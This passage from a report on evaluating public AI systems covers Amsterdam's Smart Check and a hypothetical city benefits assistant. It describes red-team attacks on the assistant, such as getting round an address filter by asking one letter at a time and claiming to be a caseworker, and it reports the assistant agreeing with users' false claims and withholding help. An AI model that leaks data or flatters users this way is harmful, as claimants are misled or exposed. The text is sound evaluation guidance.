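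The same exercise could have protected honest applicants by looking for harmless differences that triggered a flag, such as a rounded figure or an address registered late. It would also have shown how much of the model the city could safely publish, since the openness that let journalists examine Smart Check could also have helped someone evade it.

Caseworkers could also send unflagged applications to the enforcement department, so one who distrusted a certain kind of applicant could bypass the model. Testers could have submitted matched pairs of invented applications, differing only in the applicant's name, to see which ones staff sent to enforcement. They could also have attached false flags to 50 sound applications and counted how many flags the first reviewer removed. The city's promise of "meaningful human intervention" depended on that reviewer, and training staff not to trust the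 model too much doesn't show whether they still do.

### Two readings of the outcome

The safeguards arguably worked. The city tested its model on about 1,600 real applications and stopped because it could not rule out discrimination. By contrast, the childcare benefits scandal, in which the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud, went on for six years and led to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. Amsterdam also disclosed enough for outsiders to check its work, which few governments do.

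This reading overstates what the earlier checks achieved. The project went ahead after the internal assessments and Deloitte's review, and the reweighted model looked ready when it was tested. The project stopped because of the pilot and a politician who was willing to act on an uncertain result against his team's wishes.

On the other reading, the project should never have begun. The council that represented benefit recipients had said so 20 months before the city stopped, and its advice cost almost nothing. The city's rough estimate is that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus Deloitte's fee. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had supported the project, now says that the city won't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

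The failed pilot supported the council's prediction that the system might discriminate. It doesn't settle whether the council was right to oppose scoring applicants, because the council would have objected even if the model had worked. The strongest point in favour of that objection is that the city spent years testing whether it could build a fair model before its elected council had debated whether it wanted one.

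Ending the project also left the old process in place. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that the city went back to relying on caseworkers after its own test had shown they were biased. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says her group had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

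## How to choose and combine the methods for one system

Each of the four methods suits a different decision.

| | Red-teaming | Impact assessment | External audit | Public consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Can someone make the system fail? | Whom could it harm, and should the project go ahead? | Does it meet a stated standard? | What do the people affected want and fear? |
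| Object examined | A working version | The plan and its setting | The system, its records or the organisation | The plan, and people's experience of the service |
| Timing | Before launch and after big changes | Before buying or building, with later reviews | Before launch for repairs, after it for results | From the first idea onwards |
| Evidence produced | Failures that an engineer can reproduce | Forecasts, safeguards and a reasoned decision | A measured result with a stated level of confidence | Testimony, preferences and a record of the replies |
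| People needed | Testers who know attacks, the subject and the users | Officials from several departments, and the developer | Independent testers with good access | Affected people, a facilitator and interpreters |
| Harm typically missed | Patterns that show only in totals | Failures nobody predicted | Anything outside the criteria | Technical faults that users can't see |

An organisation that hasn't decided whether to buy a system needs an impact assessment and a consultation, because it has nothing to attack or measure yet. It needs a red team shortly before launch, and an audit if it has made promises about results. A system that can cause people to lose money, housing or care will probably need all four methods at some point.

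### A plan for the benefits assistant

Suppose the city first thinks of its benefits assistant in month 1 and launches it in month 10. All figures in this plan are invented.

| Month | What the city does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the short scan, interviews 20 claimants and carers, and puts one official in charge | A decision to assess the idea in full |
| 2–3 | Writes the first impact assessment and asks a citizens' jury to compare the assistant with two more advisers | A list of 24 harms, a count of carers who claim now, and the jury's advice to the council |
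| 4 | Chooses the assistant, on conditions, and signs a contract | Access for testers and the auditor, repair deadlines, and the right to delay |
| 5–7 | Waits for the supplier to adapt the assistant, while the council's audit committee hires an auditor | A test or measure for each harm |
| 8 | Updates the assessment using a working version, and runs the red team | A log of findings |
| 9 | Has the supplier make repairs and the auditor check them | A report to the council committee that decides on the launch |
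| 10 | Opens the assistant to one visitor in ten | Early complaints and conversation logs |
| 11–14 | Opens it to everyone, has the auditor grade real answers, and interviews people who did not apply | Accuracy by language, and reasons for giving up |
| 15–21 | Makes further repairs and takes complaints to a standing panel of claimants | Changes to the list of harms |
| 22 | Compares the first year with the forecasts | A decision to keep, change or drop the assistant |

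The city signs the contract after the first assessment and the jury, so it can still choose the advisers. The conditions are the two promises claimants won earlier, about discouraging advice and the walk-in desk. Singh and colleagues criticise public red-teaming events for letting people evaluate only systems that a company has already built. In this plan, some claimants influence the purchase in month 3 and then red-team the product in month 8.

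Majumdar and colleagues would also red-team at the idea stage, asking whether the problem needs AI at all and how someone might abuse the solution. The city could give two sceptical officials an afternoon in month 2 to do this. Majumdar and colleagues would also examine a system's retirement. If the city drops the assistant in month 22, it has to decide what to do with the logs and how to redirect residents who rely on it.

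### Sorting the 24 harms

The assessors and the claimants first list the harms separately. The assessors name 18 and the claimants name 16. Ten harms are on both lists, so there are 24 different harms in total (18 + 16 − 10).

Keeping the lists separate lets the city estimate how many harms both groups missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. The assessors found 18 harms, including ten (62.5%) of the 16 that the claimants named. If the assessors found the same share of all harms, the total is 18/0.625, or about 29, so about five are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because a harm that is obvious to one group tends to be obvious to the other.

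For each harm, the official in charge then asks whether a single conversation could show it and, if not, whether it would show in figures the city can collect.

| Where the harm would show | Number | Examples | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one conversation | 9 | The assistant reveals an address, invents a benefit or coaches a false claim | Red-team task |
| Only in totals | 8 | Spanish speakers get worse advice; fewer carers claim than before | Audit measure |
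| In neither | 7 | A resident gives up without telling anyone; a violent partner reads her questions on a shared phone | Complaints and follow-up interviews |

Some concerns need more than one kind of test. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning* (Briggs, Westling and Skeadas) describes a hypothetical school concerned that pupils rely too much on a chatbot. In a field test (a trial in which people use the system normally), pupils take a quiz and evaluators look at whether they question the chatbot's wrong corrections. In a one-day red-team workshop, teachers, pupils and IT staff try to make the chatbot write finished essays, and note which of the successful prompts an ordinary pupil might type. The city should likewise record which successful prompts an ordinary resident might type, because a failure that residents could cause by accident is more urgent than one that takes an expert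 an hour to produce.

The wording of the nine red-team tasks will affect what the testers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 versions of red-team instructions, had a language model follow each one, and sent 22,500 attacks to five models. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they included a formal definition of the harm.

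For the city, this suggests giving testers tasks like "find any way to harm a claimant's privacy" or "get the new address of a woman who has left a violent partner" rather than "make the assistant disclose personal data". The graders still need definitions, but the testers may do better without them. This advice is tentative because the attackers were language models and a higher success rate doesn't mean they found more kinds of harm.

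The tasks should also count withholding useful information as a failure. A benefits assistant that refuses to discuss carers is safe in one sense, but it doesn't help carers. In a pilot evaluation by the US standards agency NIST (2025), red-teamers succeeded if they got an application either to release forbidden information or to withhold information it was supposed to give.

The city should invite some of the claimants it consulted to join the red team. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) argues that including members of the groups concerned is essential when testing for stereotypes. Some of the replies may upset claimants, so the city should have someone available to talk with them afterwards.

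### Three harms from discovery to repair

The first harm is that the assistant reveals a claimant's address. The assistant has access to the city's records so that it can look up the progress of a claim. A tester poses as a claimant who has forgotten which address she gave, and in six of 200 attempts the assistant tells her a street name. The city's head of digital services gets 21 days to have this fixed. The supplier adds a filter that blocks addresses, but the red team gets round it by asking for the address one letter at a time. The supplier then removes the assistant's access to addresses.

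The auditor confirms this from the system's permissions. That is better evidence than 200 attempts without a failure, which could still occur with a failure rate of about 1.5%. The drawback of the repair is that residents now have to phone to check which address the city holds.

The harm of worse advice in Spanish shows only across many answers. In month 13 the auditor grades 1,040 real answers in each of the five languages. In English 1,009 are correct (97%), and in Spanish 957 are correct (92%). The upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval for Spanish is about 93.4%, so accuracy in Spanish is clearly below the 95% the city promised. The auditor reads the incorrect answers and finds that the Spanish rulebook uses a word for "carer" that can also mean a paid care worker, so the assistant has been telling relatives that the benefit is not for them.

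The city stops giving eligibility advice in Spanish and sends those residents to a telephone line while the supplier corrects the rulebook. The assistant then answers 1,000 of 1,040 new questions correctly (96.2%, with a lower limit of about 95.2%), and the city restores the service. The city also has to find the residents it misled, about 800 if 10,000 conversations took place in Spanish during those three months. It writes to everyone who left contact details and asks the carers' charity to help reach the others.

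The last harm is that a resident gives up without telling anyone. The city phones 150 people who agreed to a follow-up call, and 60 of them have not applied. Fourteen of the 60 say they didn't apply because the assistant listed a document they didn't have. The list was correct, so neither the red team nor the auditor had objected to it, but the city accepts substitutes for that document and the assistant never said so. The supplier changes the answer after the claimants' panel tests the new wording. In the next round of calls, five of the 62 people who haven't applied give this reason, a drop that would seldom happen by chance.

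The interviews revealed a harm that the city can test for with a single prompt, so it adds "Does the answer mention substitutes?" to the tests it runs on every update. The calls still miss people who refused to be contacted or never used the assistant. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) suggests recruiting people who don't use AI and giving their answers extra weight. The city could find some of them in the queue at the advice desk.

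### From a successful attack to a rate

The red team should also give its findings to the auditor. Suppose testers find that, in 40 of 100 attempts, the assistant agrees with a resident who confidently misstates a rule. The city still wouldn't know how many residents are affected. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends using red-teaming alongside field tests to learn whether a weakness appears in regular use, and NIST says field tests can show how often an interaction does harm, and to whom.

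The auditor therefore reads 2,000 randomly chosen conversations. In ten of them the resident misstates a rule, and in four of those the assistant agrees. That is 0.2% of the sample, which would be about 400 of the 200,000 conversations the city expects in a year. Because this estimate is based on only four cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 110 to 1,020. Even 110 cases would probably justify a repair, because each may involve someone who doesn't apply.

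### Rules that make the combination work

Each finding, like each safeguard, needs a named owner and a deadline. If the owner misses the deadline, the finding goes to the council committee automatically, so nobody has to decide whether to report a colleague.

The auditor should check the supplier's fixes against the red team's complete log, including the attacks that failed. If the log has 30 findings and the supplier says it has fixed 24, she retests all the serious ones and a random sample of the others. NTIA likewise suggests that an organisation's own assessments could be one of the main things independent evaluators verify. For the impact assessment, the auditor could check, for example, that the promised telephone line exists and that someone answers in Spanish.

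The city has already listed events that reopen the assessment, such as a new model version or a plan to close the advice desk. It should add any red-team finding that doesn't match a harm on its list. For example, if testers discover that the assistant accepts any user's claim to be a caseworker, several listed harms become more likely, and the assessors have to reconsider all of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave NVIDIA's framework 10% for how it used red-team findings, because the framework covered only risks that the company had specified beforehand. The evaluation recommended open-ended red-teaming, with a fresh analysis of related risks whenever testers find something new.

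Finally, somebody must be able to delay or stop the assistant. In this plan, the head of benefits, the data protection officer and the chair of the audit committee can each delay the launch for 30 days, and only the council committee can overrule them. The city also records the conditions for a shutdown before launch. If the assistant reveals any claimant's address, staff switch off its access to records the same day. If its accuracy in one language is clearly below 95%, it stops giving eligibility advice in that language. Agreeing on these conditions in advance makes it easier to act on uncertain results like Amsterdam's, though someone still has to enforce them.

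### How combinations fail

A common failure would be for the team running each process to assume that another team is covering a harm. For example, the red team might leave unequal treatment to the auditor, whose contract mentions only accuracy, while the assessors assume that both are checking for it. A single table listing each harm and the person responsible for checking it makes most of these gaps easy to see.

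A table covers only the harms that someone has listed. Suppose the city had both the red team and the auditor check all 24 harms, and each independently missed 30% of them. Together they would miss 9%, or about two. They would also miss the five or so harms that nobody listed, because both work from the same list. So the red team still needs its session without set tasks, and the other processes need some time for open search too. The city could also copy a question from NIST's pilot, which asked red-teamers afterwards whether they had produced harmful results outside the assigned scenario.

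Having one team do everything saves money and requires fewer meetings, but the team will tend to repeat its own mistakes. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red-teaming. At several organisations, the same people attacked the system and worked on its defences. One interviewee said that red-teamers who knew how the developers had trained a model looked for faults along the same lines and became less creative. If the city can afford only one outside firm for both the assessment and the red-teaming, it should at least hire a different firm for the audit.

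Managers may also resist findings that come late. Eleven of the interviewees described red-teaming that began after the software was built, and four described it starting just before release. One tester's manager hinted on the fifth day that the team should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. In a test of weather prediction software, managers ordered the red team to stop attacking after it paused the system's sensors. The sample is small and more than half the interviewees had under a year's experience, but managers with a launch date to meet would be tempted to do the same in most countries.

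Problems become expensive for the city once it has signed the contract. If it signs in month 4 without a right to delay, a serious finding in month 8 starts an argument over who pays, and the supplier could truthfully say that it delivered what the city ordered. The city would be in a stronger position if it held back part of the price until the auditor had confirmed the repairs.

### Whether joint use finds more

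NIST's pilot offers some direct evidence that different tests find different problems. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST tested them with fixed prompts, red-teamers and people using them normally, and then combined expert judgements with the testers' own opinions. These are its three example results, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

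| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide that should avoid spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

A different method gives the worst score for each system. Red-teaming alone would have made the meal planner look much safer than the fixed prompts did, although there were only eight fixed prompts, including a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". For the TV guide, experts judged the red-team conversations slightly worse than the ordinary ones (3.75 against 3.58). Field testing gave the worst score there only because the users' own ratings were so poor, which is a good reason to collect user ratings as well as expert ones.

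Three examples are too few to show how often this happens. The overall score in each example is also the worst of its three scores, so adding a method can never lower the measured risk. The pilot combined three kinds of testing, but did not include an impact assessment, an external audit or a consultation. It supports testing a system in more than one way, but provides little evidence about the full plan for the city.

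New frameworks explain how to combine methods. CIRCLE has six stages, from asking people what matters to them to monitoring, and each stage produces a document that the next one uses. Schwartz and colleagues illustrate CIRCLE with a school chatbot but don't report a trial of it. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, sets out four stages for building an assessment from several tests. In September NIST added a planning manual for evaluations like its pilot. *Impact Matters!* (2026) brings impact assessment and auditing closer together with an audit of a project's social effects that shows which questions matter at each stage of a system's life.

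*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which proposes another such framework, acknowledges that one-off audits may find similar problems. It argues that a standard process makes results easier to compare and finds problems earlier, when they usually cost less to fix. That seems the safer claim for now. There is good reason to expect that using the methods together will find more problems, because they examine different things, but nobody can yet say how much more a city would find for its money.

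### What to keep on a small budget

Schwartz and colleagues admit that their approach is slower and more expensive than automated tests, and that many teams could not sustain it on their own. Most systems don't need it. For a tool that answers questions about library opening hours, the short scan, a button for reporting mistakes and a named person who reads the reports are enough. NTIA says independent evaluations may be necessary for the riskiest systems, which leaves organisations free to check many other systems themselves.

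The benefits assistant isn't low-risk, so a city with little money should shrink each process before it drops one. Grading accounts for much of the cost. At five minutes an answer, the 5,200 answers in the first audit take about 430 hours. Grading only 200 answers in each language takes about 80 hours, but even if 96% of the answers in a language are right, the lower 95% confidence limit is only about 93.7%. The city could no longer say with 95% confidence that it had kept its promise of 95% accuracy, and it should tell residents so.

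| Process | Full plan | Small budget |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Two rounds, with outside moderators | One round before the contract and a half-day update before launch |
| Consultation | Interviews, a citizens' jury and a standing panel | Ten paid interviews, and a second call to the same people after launch |
| Red-teaming | Specialists and claimants, with several rounds of retests | A one-day workshop with advisers, claimants and one security tester |
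| Audit | 1,040 answers in each language, plus checks on repairs | 200 answers in each language, plus checks on the serious repairs |

Whatever its budget, the city should keep the early list of harms, the right to delay and the independent check on serious repairs. These cost little compared with the testing, and without them the city may pay for findings that nobody acts on. It would lose less by dropping the citizens' jury, provided the council still publicly compares the assistant with the two advisers.

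Several cities could split some costs by buying similar assistants and sharing attack prompts, graders and an auditor. Each city would still have to test its assistant on its own benefit rules and talk to its own residents. If even the smaller plan is too expensive, the city should hire the advisers.
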